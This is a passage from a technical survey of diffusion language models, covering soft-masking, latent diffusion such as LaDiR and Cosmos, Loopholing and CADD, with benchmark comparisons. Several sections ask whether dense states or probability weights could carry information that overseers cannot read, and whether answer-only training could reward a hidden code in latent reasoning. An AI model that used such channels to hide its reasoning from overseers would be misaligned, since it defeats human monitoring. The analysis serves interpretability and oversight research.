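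Self-conditioning raised TESS's SARI score on text simplification from 44.1 to 52.2 with the original method and to 54.2 with averaging. The original method scored higher than averaging on BLEU, 43.3 to 40.8.

### The same state at seven billion parameters

In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, and trained it further as a simplex diffusion model on about 45 billion tokens. They then trained it to follow instructions and generated answers in 100 steps. The table compares the resulting model with Mistral and with DiffuLlama, a masked diffusion model adapted from Llama. SQuAD tests questions about a given passage, and BBH tests general reasoning.

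| Model | SQuAD | BBH | GSM8K | GSM8K after extra math training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 86.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| Mistral, further trained on the same data | 71.4 | 32.2 | 40.7 | |
| TESS 2 | 85.4 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| DiffuLlama | 34.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 63.1 |

TESS 2 nearly matched Mistral at answering questions but was far worse at reasoning. The second row shows that the extra training data also hurt Mistral, but far too little to explain the gap. A version of TESS 2 built on a newer Mistral scored 36.5 on GSM8K, while its autoregressive counterpart scored 54.7. TESS 2 overtook Mistral after training on a large set of math problems, so the design can solve such problems with suitable training data.

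Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, kept rising as the number of denoising steps increased to 1,000, but scores on AlpacaEval, which tests general answers, fell sharply after 500 steps because the text became repetitive. Tae and colleagues also tracked the probability of the top word at each position. The text was largely settled about 60% of the way through, and later parts sometimes settled before earlier ones. An overseer could follow this from the saved predictions well before the final text exists.

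### Guesses inside the blanks

Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, brought distributions into masked diffusion. A plain masked model gives every blank the same mask embedding m. Their method, soft-masking, replaces it at each position that the sampler leaves blank:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} \pi_i\, e_i$$

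Here $e_i$ are the embeddings of the k likeliest words from the previous pass, and $\pi_i$ are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the first blank in "the cat ▢ on the ▢" has "sat" at 0.60, "slept" at 0.30 and "lay" at 0.05. With k = 3, the next pass receives the mask embedding blended with an average of the three word embeddings, weighted 63% "sat", 32% "slept" and 5% "lay".

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the entropy H of the whole distribution:

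$$\lambda = \omega_s \cdot \sigma\big(\omega_a(-H - \omega_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns the three $\omega$ values. At their initial values, an even split between two words gets about 59% of the maximum weight and an even split between four gets about 1%, so a very uncertain blank is almost a plain mask.

Soft-masking training uses the two passes of self-conditioning, and no gradient flows through the first. Because soft-masking adds only three parameters and works in the embedding space the model already uses, developers can add it to a trained model.

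Hersche and colleagues first trained a 169-million-parameter MDLM from scratch on web text. With 1,024 steps, soft-masking raised MAUVE from 0.034 to 0.602. The extra pass in training could explain some of this gain, but a model trained with half as many updates, and so the same compute as the baseline, still scored 0.596. With a sampler that remasks tokens, soft-masking reached 0.774, slightly above an autoregressive model at 0.760. The soft-masking model's perplexity bound on held-out text was 21.47, compared with 23.21 for MDLM and 21.90 for the model of Jo and colleagues, which carries a full hidden state.

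They then fine-tuned Dream and its coding version, Dream-Coder. Each cell shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then accuracy with soft-masking. MBPP is a set of basic programming problems.

| Model and test | One step per 4 tokens | One step per 2 tokens | One step per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HumanEval | 19.0 → 24.8 | 33.0 → 38.3 | 59.5 → 57.8 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 59.5 → 62.3 | 76.5 → 79.4 | 82.9 → 84.0 |
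| Dream-Coder, MBPP | 25.9 → 33.2 | 49.8 → 56.2 | 65.6 → 67.0 |

The gains from soft-masking are largest when the sampler takes few steps and mostly disappear when it writes one token per step. This suggests that soft-masking mainly helps coordinate blanks filled at the same step, because each position has already received the others' likely words from the step before. If the blends were mainly extending a long calculation, we would expect the gains to grow with the number of steps.

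Soft-masking helped most in the early steps, which supports this explanation because the canvas is nearly empty then and a list of guesses adds the most. With one step per four tokens, average accuracy on four tests was 31.4% without soft-masking and 34.4% with it. Using it in only the first 20% of the steps gave 33.3%, while leaving it out of only those steps gave 30.0%.

*Lost in Interpolation* argues that the blend itself is flawed, because word embeddings in this model all have about the same length and a straight average of embeddings that point in different directions is shorter. Averaging along the surface of a sphere instead raised MAUVE from 0.0231 to 0.0354 with 256 steps, compared with 0.0176 without feedback. All three scores are low, and the runs continued training for only 7,000 steps. The average $\lambda$ had fallen by then to 0.030 for the straight blend and 0.056 for the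 spherical one, so both models had learned to use very little feedback. At a weight of 0.030, the straight blend is only about 2% shorter than the mask embedding, so length is unlikely to explain the gain unless it comes from a few confident positions with much larger weights.

Hersche and colleagues found that $\omega_s$ rose to nearly 1 over 100,000 steps of continued training. The two results don't conflict, because $\omega_s$ is only an upper limit and uncertain blanks get much less. The limit stayed much lower in the Dream models. Hersche and colleagues suggest that Dream needs the mask embedding to identify which positions are still blank.

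### Different distributions, same vector

All these models keep several candidate words for each position, whereas written text has only one. But they store each position's candidates separately, so the distributions don't record which candidates go together, such as "she" with "sells" and "they" with "sell".

The network also receives less than the full distribution. Return to the three-word vocabulary and give each word an embedding of one number: −1 for "cold", 0 for "mild" and 1 for "hot". The two guesses

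$$(0,\,1,\,0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$$

both average to 0. An overseer who saves the distributions sees certainty in one case and a coin toss in the other, but the network gets the same input. The triangle has two dimensions and the embedding has one, so averaging has to discard something.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes such collisions rarer. If the embeddings have D numbers and no special alignment, two different distributions over the same D + 1 words can't give the same vector. Two short lists of likely words will therefore almost always stay distinct. Information is lost through the thousands of unlikely words, whose probabilities can shift in ways that cancel out.

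### A list of guesses or a code?

These states are most naturally read as drafts. With k = 1, which Hersche and colleagues used for code, each blank carries one word and one weight. An overseer could print "sat, 0.4" at every step and lose only the weight's remaining decimals. The saved guesses also show revisions that don't appear in the final text. In one eight-token run, the model's confident guess for the second word was "search", but the sampler then wrote "word".

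The full distribution is a different matter. As Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, set out, a masked model computes it from the last hidden state h. If the projection to logits is linear and $u_a$ is its row of weights for word a, then any two words satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h$$

Each pair gives one equation, so D + 1 exact probabilities are usually enough to solve for all D numbers in the hidden state h. The exact distribution can therefore encode all of h, even though a reader who looks only at the top five words sees a list of guesses.

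Little of this survives the averaging, since a word with a probability of 0.0001 moves the average by a ten-thousandth of its embedding. Keeping only the top k words removes still more. With k = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a soft-masked blank can carry about 47 bits in its choice of words and, at 16 bits per number, at most 48 in its weights. That is several times what a written token holds and under 1% of what a 768-number hidden state holds. A reader could miss a signal in the weights, because 0.632 and 0.633 look alike on a printout.

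The experiments give no sign that models use this extra capacity. Hersche and colleagues compared different values of k on Dream, averaging accuracy over four tests and three step counts. Accuracy was 48.7% with three words, 48.5% with one and 47.8% with the whole vocabulary, against 46.5% for ordinary masking. These are single training runs, so the small differences mean little, but including unlikely words evidently brought no large benefit. On the small model, the researchers also let gradients flow back into the first pass, but perplexity didn't improve.

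Training that rewards only the final answer might change this. Hersche and colleagues propose reinforcement learning to make better use of the feedback. This training would reinforce any use of the weights that raised the score, whether or not a person could read it. To check for a signal that people can't read, developers could round the weights, or cut the distribution to a few words as researchers have done with DiffusionGemma, and see whether the answers get worse.

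## What can diffusion over compressed text representations carry?

In the simplex models, every number in the state belongs to a known word. A text autoencoder, such as the one in LD4LG, breaks that link. Its encoder E turns a passage w into N vectors of d numbers each, and its decoder D turns the vectors back into words. Training rewards the pair for recovering the passage:

$$z = E(w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\log p_D(w \mid z)$$

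A compressed representation of a passage usually has fewer vectors, called latents, than the passage has tokens, so no latent stands for a particular word. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from the latents of real passages, with a squared-error loss like the one Diffusion-LM applies to word embeddings.

To write a new passage, the sampler starts from random vectors and refines them over T steps. No text exists until the decoder runs at the end.

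### Three early autoencoders

Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation*, built LD4LG from BART and FLAN-T5, two pretrained encoder-decoder models. They froze each pretrained model and trained two small networks between its encoder and decoder. One compresses the encoder's output from up to 49,152 numbers to 2,048, arranged as 32 vectors of 64. The other expands these vectors for the decoder, which writes the text from left to right.

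The BART version of LD4LG reproduced five-sentence stories almost perfectly. Its new stories, generated in 250 steps, scored 0.716 on MAUVE, compared with 0.043 for Diffusion-LM in 2,000 steps and 0.788 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Diffusion over BART's uncompressed vectors scored 0.605, and LD4LG reached that quality in about a quarter of the time.

PLANNER, from 2023, uses a similar method. A fine-tuned BERT encodes a passage into 16 vectors, a diffusion model generates such vectors, and GPT-2 turns them into text. According to *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), PLANNER was meant to reduce repetition in long passages. Kang, Zhang and colleagues also trained it on math problems, where it averaged 13.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 15.7% for LD4LG and 41.3% for an ordinary autoregressive model.

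In both systems a strong autoregressive decoder helps produce the text, which makes it hard to tell what the diffusion model contributes. *TEncDM* (Shabalin, Meshchaninov and colleagues, 2024) removes this difficulty with a decoder that writes all positions at once. TEncDM keeps one vector per token, taken from BERT's last layer, so it doesn't compress the text. The decoder trains on slightly noisy vectors and learns to correct the diffusion model's errors. As in the Wikipedia tests of self-conditioning, the BERT vectors worked far better than BERT's plain word embeddings, with a MAUVE of 0.874.

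### Cosmos and the cost of perfect reconstruction

In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) asked how far TEncDM's vectors can be compressed. Their system, Cosmos, encodes a text with a frozen BERT, then uses a 12-layer compressor to reduce BERT's output to a fixed number of vectors. A decompressor of the same design expands them, and a final layer predicts all the tokens at once.

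When reconstruction was the only goal, 16 vectors were enough to store 512 tokens without error. Each vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the 16 vectors can hold about 197,000 bits, far more than the roughly 7,600 needed for 512 tokens from BERT's vocabulary.

Diffusion over such vectors worked badly, however. With 128-token texts in 16 vectors, the generated stories scored 0.294 on MAUVE. The autoencoder had assigned texts to scattered points and left the regions between them undefined, and a diffusion model often lands in those regions. Meshchaninov and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training in three ways, each added to the one before:

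| Autoencoder training | MAUVE of generated stories |
|---|---|
| Recover the words | 0.294 |
| Also recover BERT's vectors | 0.464 |
| Also recover them from damaged copies | 0.767 |
| Also zero out 40% of the numbers in the latents | 0.836 |

The final version beat TEncDM's uncompressed vectors, which scored 0.762. Quality also rose with the number of latent vectors used to represent the same 128 tokens. Eight vectors scored 0.403, 32 scored 0.901 and 128 scored 0.940, close to the 0.953 of real stories.

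On summarization and question writing, Cosmos scored slightly above a GPT-2 of similar size. It took 36.6 seconds per batch on 512-token texts, against 42.8 for GPT-2, but was much slower than GPT-2 on 128-token texts. On Wikipedia, its MAUVE was only 0.173 even with 128 vectors. TEncDM scored 0.109 in that comparison, far below the 0.874 in its own paper, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable. Compression also remains uncommon. The continuous models of 2026 that Ollu and Komodakis compare all keep one vector per token.

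### A latent plan for a masked model

*DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) combines compressed latents with masked diffusion. Its model, LaDiff, has an encoder based on the one in Cosmos and a decoder that is an MDLM with an added attention layer for reading the latents. The sampler first produces the latents in 200 diffusion steps, then holds them fixed while the masked model fills in the words, so the latents act like a prompt.

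The plan helps the masked model coordinate the words it fills in at the same step, since all of them depend on the same latents. On 1,024-token web texts, LaDiff lowered generative perplexity from 90.5 to 62.9 and raised MAUVE from 0.74 to 0.82. With 64 decoding steps, it beat an MDLM that took 1,024, and it ran seven times faster.

Lemercier and colleagues also varied how much damage the autoencoder had to tolerate in training. In every row below, 512 latents represent 1,024 tokens.

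| Autoencoder training | Tokens recovered | MAUVE of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage (LaDiff) | 69.4% | 0.82 |
| Moderate damage | 75.2% | 0.71 |
| Light damage | 81.1% | 0.24 |
| Heavy damage, but the decoder sees the latents more often | 92.2% | 0.21 |

An MDLM without any latents recovered 45.2%. The best autoencoder for generation was therefore the one whose latents carried the least information about the exact words. Ten texts decoded from one set of latents were much more alike than texts decoded from different sets, but not identical, so an overseer who decodes LaDiff's latents gets one of many texts that fit the plan.

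DiLaDiff, the distilled version, produces the latents in five steps. Each step takes two passes of the network, because the model recomputes its self-conditioning input each time. With 64 decoding steps, its MAUVE was 0.79, against 0.81 for the 200-step original. Cutting the passes used to generate latents from 200 to 10 thus lost little quality, which suggests that ordinary web text doesn't require a long chain of dense steps. Web text involves little reasoning, though, and the experiment included no reasoning tasks.

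### LaDiR reasons in latents before it answers

Kang and colleagues applied latent diffusion to chain-of-thought reasoning. Their system, LaDiR, replaces the written reasoning of an ordinary language model, such as LLaMA 3.1 8B, with blocks of latents. Each block represents one sentence of reasoning, and only the answer appears as text.

The autoencoder comes first, with a fine-tuned copy of the language model as its encoder and a frozen copy as its decoder. In the main configuration, the encoder turns each sentence into four latent vectors of 512 numbers. These can hold nearly 33,000 bits, while an average sentence has 22 tokens and needs about 370 bits. Training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the latent vectors and replaces 30% of the input tokens with random ones. Without the noise, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 68.3%.

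The language model then learns to generate blocks with flow matching. For a clean block $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, the noisy block is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - z_0$, so that the sampler can move from noise (t = 1) back to a clean block (t = 0). Positions within a block attend to each other, and each block can read the finished blocks before it. After each block, a small classifier decides whether to start another or to write the answer. The whole objective is

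$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}}$$

with the weights that Kang and colleagues used for math. The second term measures how well the model predicts the answer's words, and the third trains the classifier.

LaDiR's training has two stages. In the first, the earlier blocks are always the encoder's latents for the correct reasoning. In the second, the model generates its own blocks in 10 denoising steps each, and the gradient from the answer passes back through those steps. This is a form of backpropagation through time, which ordinary self-conditioning prevents with a stop-gradient.

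On seven math benchmarks, LaDiR averaged 43.5%, compared with 41.3% for the same LLaMA model trained to write out its reasoning. Coconut, which reasons in hidden states without diffusion, averaged 31.9%. LaDiR had no advantage on GSM8K (84.8% against 84.9%). On four code benchmarks, a version of LaDiR built on Qwen3 8B averaged 74.5%, against 69.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Accuracy averaged over the math benchmarks rose by 11.7 points from 5 denoising steps to 10, and by another 9.8 points from 10 steps to 50. This differs from soft-masking, where the gains shrank as steps were added, and it is what we would expect if some of the reasoning happened during denoising. But extra steps also make any flow sampler follow its path more precisely, so the gain could come from cleaner latents instead of a longer calculation.

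### How much can persist

In all these systems, the state is dense at every step, and a chain of computation can run through all T passes. LD4LG's sampler adds fresh noise at each of its 250 steps, which hides fine detail in the vectors. The samplers in TEncDM, Cosmos and LaDiff are deterministic and add none. All the latent models except LaDiR, whose description doesn't include it, also use self-conditioning. In LD4LG, self-conditioning raised MAUVE from 0.480 to 0.716.

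LaDiR's chain continues from block to block, because each block depends on the finished blocks before it. Its solution to a problem about gold and silver coins has seven blocks. At 50 steps per block, that allows up to 350 passes in a row before LaDiR writes its first word. A later section gives this depth for each design.

Compressed text representations also suit intermediate results better than ordinary self-conditioning does. For the problem 17 × 6 + 5, a sentence such as "17 × 6 = 102" would get its own block, and the next block could use the 102 even though the model never wrote it as text. With LaDiR, the overseer no longer has a written chain of thought to read, but can use a decoder to produce a version of it.

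### Decoding the state before it is finished

Kang and colleagues ran their decoder on the latents at successive noise levels. In one Countdown puzzle, the model had to make 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25:

| Noise level t | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 1 | "I ex1" |
| 0.8 | 43+8=51, 54-24=30, 51+30=81 |
| 0.7 | 43+10=53, 54-25=28, 53+28=81 |
| 0.6 | 43+9=52, 54-27=27, 52+27=79 |
| 0.5 | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+28=80 |
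| 0.4 | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+30=82 |
| 0.25 and below | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+29=81 |

The decoded text had the form of a solution very early. At t = 0.8 the sums were correct and reached 81, but they used 8 and 24, which are not among the given numbers. The text was probably readable so soon because the autoencoder was trained with noise. Dividing $z_t$ by 1 − t gives the clean block plus noise with a standard deviation of t/(1 − t), which equals 3 at t = 0.75. From that point on, the noise is no stronger than what the autoencoder learned to tolerate.

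In the table, the last sum changes from 80 to 82 to 81 while the correct 52 and 29 are already in place. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the model correcting its arithmetic, but a decoder that is off by one on a noisy vector would produce the same pattern. Decoding the network's clean estimate at each step would help distinguish the two explanations.

For Countdown, Kang and colleagues turned off the answer text and scored what the decoder produced from a single block at the end of denoising. With four numbers, the decoded text was a correct solution 76.6% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a fine-tuned LLaMA and 51.2% for a fine-tuned LLaDA. They give only examples for the intermediate denoising steps.

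Other tests used latents of real texts. Meshchaninov and colleagues added noise as large as the latents' variation, and Cosmos still recovered the text almost perfectly. In a story-generation run, the noise falls to that level only in about the last 25 of 200 steps. Lemercier and colleagues found that as they added noise, the meaning of the decoded text changed gradually, and synonyms replaced some words.

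A tolerant decoder helps oversight by making the state readable earlier, but it also lets the vectors change a good deal while the decoded words stay the same. Meshchaninov and colleagues measured something close to this by decoding a generated latent, encoding the resulting text again and comparing the two latents. The mean squared difference was 0.721 with the plain autoencoder and 0.499 with the full training. If they used the normalized latents, two unrelated texts would differ by about 2, so the difference with full training was roughly a quarter of that. They treat this difference as error from the diffusion model, and that may be all it is, but the decoded text doesn't account for it.

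Decoders built from language models also write plausible text even when the vectors carry little information, so the fluency of a decoded sentence is poor evidence that the vectors contained its content. For a question about the ages of three people's iPhones, LaDiR's decoder at t = 0.9 produced one sentence about Alice and Bob, who are not in the question, and another about someone's Instagram account.

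### Text-like latents or right answers

Cosmos and LaDiff train an autoencoder to reconstruct passages and a diffusion model to match the latents of real passages. If the diffusion model also stored information in a latent for its own later use, that would only raise the loss, although small deviations would raise it very little.

LaDiR's first stage works much the same way. The answer term teaches the model to read latents, but it can't change them because they come from the encoder. In the second stage, the learning signal reaches the blocks that the model generates, so the answer term can change them. It favors any change that makes the correct answer more likely, whether or not the decoder can turn that change into text. The flow-matching term, which has five times the weight of the answer term, still pulls the model toward text, and Kang and colleagues kept it to stop the latents from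 collapsing. As they define it, however, this term applies to noisy copies of encoded sentences, not to the generated blocks.

Without the second training stage, LaDiR's average math accuracy was 27.9% instead of 43.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to error accumulation: a model that has only seen perfect earlier blocks does badly when it has to build on blocks it generated itself. That is a good explanation, and it doesn't require a hidden code. But the same training would also reward a hidden code, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

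LaDiR produces its answer directly from the vectors, without using the decoder. In the coin problem, the second decoded block gives the number of silver coins as "x + 30 gold coins", although the first block had set that number to x. The later blocks have the right equation, and the answer of 70 gold coins is correct. Either the decoder decoded a correct vector wrongly or a later block corrected a wrong one, and the decoded text alone isn't enough to tell which.

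## What does a hidden-state path add to masked diffusion?

Plain masked diffusion gives each new pass only the current text, including any remaining masks. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 keep that text but add a vector at each position. Loopholing adds the network's last hidden state, Residual Context Diffusion adds an average of the vectors for likely words, and CADD adds a noisy vector like those in continuous diffusion. All three outperform the masked models they build on, but the reason is harder to establish. The vectors might carry a calculation forward from step to step, or they might only let the network avoid repeating the same predictions.

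### The sampling wall

The sampling wall is the loss of the model's word probabilities when the sampler picks a single token. Jo and colleagues illustrate it with a two-word vocabulary. Suppose the network gives the words probabilities of [0.49, 0.51] in one run and [0.20, 0.80] in another, and the sampler draws the second word both times. The two canvases now match, so the next pass has no information about whether the choice was nearly a coin toss or fairly confident.

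Jo and colleagues attribute two faults to the sampling wall. One is idle steps, in which the sampler fills no blank, so the next pass starts from the same canvas. In MDLM runs on 1,024-token texts, they counted an average of 4.8 idle steps out of 256, 69 out of 512, and 376 out of 1,024.

These counts are almost exactly what MDLM's random fill rule produces on its own. The rule fills each position at a step that is equally likely to be any of the T steps, so the expected number of steps that fill nothing is

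$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^{1024}$$

which gives 4.7, 69.2 and 376.5. The network's predictions don't enter into it. LLaDA loses the same probabilities but fills a set number of blanks per step, so it has no idle steps. The sampling wall explains only why an idle step achieves nothing: the canvas is the same, so the prediction is too.

The other fault is oscillation. When the sampler draws an unlikely word, the next pass receives no information about the word's low probability, and its predictions for the remaining blanks can shift toward that word. Another unlikely draw can then shift them in a different direction.

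A perfect predictor that fills one token at a time needs only the canvas. The lost probabilities can therefore help only when the sampler fills several blanks at once, or when a single pass of the network doesn't reach the right answer.

### How Loopholing works

Loopholing sends the hidden state around the sampler. At a single position, say the first blank in "the cat ▢ on the ▢", one step goes as follows:

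1. The model looks up the embedding of the symbol on the canvas, here the mask.
2. It takes the hidden state that the previous step computed at this position, rescales it and adds it to the embedding.
3. The transformer processes these sums at all positions and produces a new hidden state at each.
4. The usual projection turns the new hidden state into word probabilities, and MDLM's rule either draws a word or leaves the mask.
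5. The next step receives the new canvas and the new hidden states.

The rescaling, called layer normalization, works on each number j in the hidden state h:

$$\text{LN}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu}{s} + \beta_j$$

Here $\mu$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in h, and the model learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Unless some of the $\gamma$ values are zero, this normalization removes only the mean and overall size of h. At a blank, the model always adds the result to the same mask embedding. The next pass therefore receives nearly all the information in the 768 numbers, and the sampler's random draws do not change them.

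For training, Jo and colleagues adapt the two passes of self-conditioning, with a hidden state in place of the clean estimate:

$$(p^0, h^0) = F(z_t,\, 0), \qquad (p^1, h^1) = F(z_t,\, \text{sg}[h^0])$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w_t \sum_{i\,:\,z_t^i = \text{mask}} \log p^1_i(x_0^i)$$

F is one pass of the network, which takes the masked text $z_t$ and a hidden state and returns word probabilities p and a new hidden state h. sg is the stop-gradient, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. Training uses two passes on 90% of the examples and ordinary MDLM training on the rest, which adds about 30% to training time. On web text, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ start at zero, so the model begins as a plain MDLM and gradually learns to use the extra vector.

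Loopholing carries a hidden state at both masked and filled positions, but the loss counts only the masked ones. Training doesn't score what the vectors at filled positions predict or reward the model for storing anything in them. An overseer can read the model's guesses at a masked position by applying the usual projection to the saved state, but the same readout may mean little at a filled position.

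### More steps, better text

On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Loopholing has a test perplexity of 21.90, 5% lower than MDLM's 23.05. The Loopholing paper's introduction mistakenly gives MDLM's perplexity as 23.82, which would make the improvement 8%. In the results table, 23.82 is the score for the version of Loopholing that uses random-token noise. That version improved on its own baseline, UDLM, by a similar amount, from 25.51.

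The gains in generated text are much larger. The table gives generative perplexity (lower is better), measured with GPT-2 Large.

| Steps | MDLM | MDLM with Loopholing | UDLM | UDLM with Loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 198.72 | 248.02 | 95.90 | 75.55 |
| 128 | 125.04 | 83.10 | 80.39 | 45.47 |
| 512 | 112.83 | 53.56 | 77.78 | 32.83 |
| 1,024 | 108.94 | 49.13 | 73.95 | 28.76 |
| 2,048 | 107.20 | 44.51 | 75.45 | 25.06 |

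At 1,024 steps, Loopholing cut generative perplexity by 55% relative to MDLM and 61% relative to UDLM. An autoregressive model scored 34.40, between the two Loopholing versions, and real text scored 14.88. Loopholing also slightly reduced the variety of words within a text. For the UDLM version, that variety was just below that of real text, which may explain a little of its lead.

The masked version of Loopholing gains more over MDLM as the number of steps grows, but it is worse than MDLM at 32 steps. Soft-masking showed the opposite pattern on Dream, with the largest gains at few steps. Loopholing also uses more computation for the same number of steps, because MDLM can skip the network on a step that changes no tokens, while Loopholing has to run it because the hidden state has changed. MDLM needs only about 650 passes for a 1,024-step run. The extra computation doesn't explain the gap,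 since Loopholing with 512 passes still scores less than half of what MDLM scores with 650 (lower is better).

Jo and colleagues also tested Loopholing on arithmetic puzzles by adding it to MGDM, a masked model designed for reasoning. On Countdown with four numbers, accuracy rose from 45% to 56.3% for a 6-million-parameter model and from 86.5% to 94.4% for an 85-million-parameter model. The larger model also improved from 35.7% to 41.3% on Countdown with five numbers, and from 47% to 63% on the Game of 24, where the target is always 24. Jo and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if it used a number that came from neither the puzzle nor an earlier line of the solution. The models write their intermediate results into the answer, so solving these puzzles doesn't require any unwritten working.

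Results on other tests were mixed. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 40.46% to 52.40%. On six multiple-choice tests, Loopholing and MDLM scored about the same.

### Residual Context Diffusion

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, start from a similar complaint. Their method, RCD, carries a soft embedding instead of a hidden state, and only at blanks. For a blank with word probabilities p over a vocabulary of V words, the next pass receives

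$$\tilde{e} = (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha \sum_{v} p(v)\,e_v, \qquad \alpha = \frac{H(p)}{\log V}$$

where m is the mask embedding, $e_v$ are the word embeddings and H is the entropy. Filled positions receive their ordinary token embedding.

RCD works like soft-masking but reverses the weights, giving the most feedback to blanks where the model is uncertain rather than confident. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an even split between "mat" and "sofa" gets a weight of 0.06, and an even split among 1,000 words gets 0.64. Hu and colleagues argue that uncertain positions carry more information that affects later steps. They compared several weighting rules, including one that rises with confidence, and theirs gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. However, they ran that comparison on a model that hadn't been trained to use the feedback, and even the best rule was slightly less accurate than no feedback.

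Hu and colleagues first fine-tune a small reference model as an ordinary masked model and freeze it. The reference model then reads each masked text and supplies the probabilities, and the target model learns to predict the missing words from the blended embeddings. The target model receives its own predictions from the previous step only at generation time. A temperature setting compensates when those predictions are sharper than the reference model's.

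Because a frozen reference model supplies the feedback throughout training, the target model isn't trained to produce feedback for its own use. It can learn to use whatever information the reference model's probabilities happen to contain, but the two models can't jointly learn how to encode information in that feedback.

Hu and colleagues tested RCD on LLaDA and on SDAR, a family of block diffusion models. The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter SDAR with blocks of 64 tokens. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a much harder high-school competition.

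| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 epochs | 82.87 | 64.20 | 7.08 | 9.79 |
| Ordinary, 8 epochs | 84.61 | 68.00 | 8.96 | 10.83 |
| RCD, 5 epochs | 86.05 | 74.40 | 18.75 | 16.04 |

RCD increases training compute by up to 50%, so the eight-epoch baseline is the fairer comparison. That baseline closes more than a third of the gap on MATH500 but little of it on AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain on the 2024 set is about three more solved problems, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

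RCD also raised SDAR's accuracy on the MinervaMath problems from 50.82% to 59.82% when both methods generated roughly 125 to 130 tokens per second. LLaDA's accuracy on them rose from 31.10% to 37.00%. LLaDA wrote one token per step in the main test, so coordination between tokens written in the same step can't explain that gain.

Hu and colleagues also tried Loopholing on the 4-billion-parameter SDAR. After one epoch of training, the model couldn't produce readable solutions, while RCD reached 66.20% on MATH500. They point out that hidden states often contain much larger numbers than input embeddings and can overwhelm them, and that large models use separate tables for input and output, so the two kinds of vector mean different things. These are real obstacles, but one epoch is a short test. Jo and colleagues had added Loopholing to an already trained MDLM, and its generative perplexity fell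 from 108.94 to 78.31 after 10,000 further training steps and to 51.51 after 200,000.

### CADD

Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion (CADD) runs masked diffusion and Gaussian diffusion side by side. In *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025) call the mask symbol an "information void" because it looks the same whatever word it hides. CADD pairs each mask with a vector that loses information about the hidden word gradually rather than all at once.

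During training, the model masks some of the tokens and receives at each masked position the sum

$$m + \sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\;e_{x_0} + \sqrt{1-\bar\gamma_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $e_{x_0}$ is the embedding of the correct word, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\gamma_t$ falls as the noise level rises. The network learns to predict the hidden word with ordinary cross-entropy. It needs only one pass per example and no stop-gradient, because the noisy vector comes from the data and not from an earlier pass.

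Generation starts from a canvas of masks, each paired with a random vector. At each step, MDLM's random rule decides which blanks to fill. For each blank that remains, the sampler moves its vector toward the model's clean estimate by the DDPM rule and adds fresh noise. Zheng and colleagues use either the embedding of the most likely word (the hard version) or a soft embedding as the clean estimate. They describe the choice as a trade-off between precise and varied output, and use the hard version in their main experiments. In the hard version, the network contributes one word per blank per step to the state, so an overseer could rebuild every vector from the saved words and random draws, as in Diffusion-LM with clamping.

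On web text, CADD beat MDLM at every number of steps, with the same model size and generation time. Its generative perplexity improved from 44.6 at 1,024 steps to 35.3 at 4,096, while MDLM's got slightly worse. For code, Zheng and colleagues trained a CADD model on the same 65 billion tokens as DiffuCoder, a masked model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with DiffuCoder, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.0% on HumanEval, from 74.2% to 75.7% on MBPP, and from 12.8% to 17.6% on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a test of more practical programming tasks.

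CADD's largest gains were on small images, where it treated each color value as a token. Compared with a masked model that used the same number of passes, it reduced FID (lower is better) from 4.66 to 2.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.91 to 3.74 on ImageNet.

### Saved guesses or stored computation?

Better output doesn't prove that these paths store a calculation that spans several steps, because the network may simply refine the guesses it receives, as Dieleman and colleagues argued of self-conditioning. This alone could make text more coherent, and CADD suggests that the effect can be large. In CADD's main version, the network passes on only top words, yet its generative perplexity at 1,024 steps (44.6) is close to Loopholing's (49.13). The two numbers come from different papers, so the comparison is rough. The gains on images also fit this explanation, since drawing a small picture doesn't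 obviously involve a long chain of reasoning.

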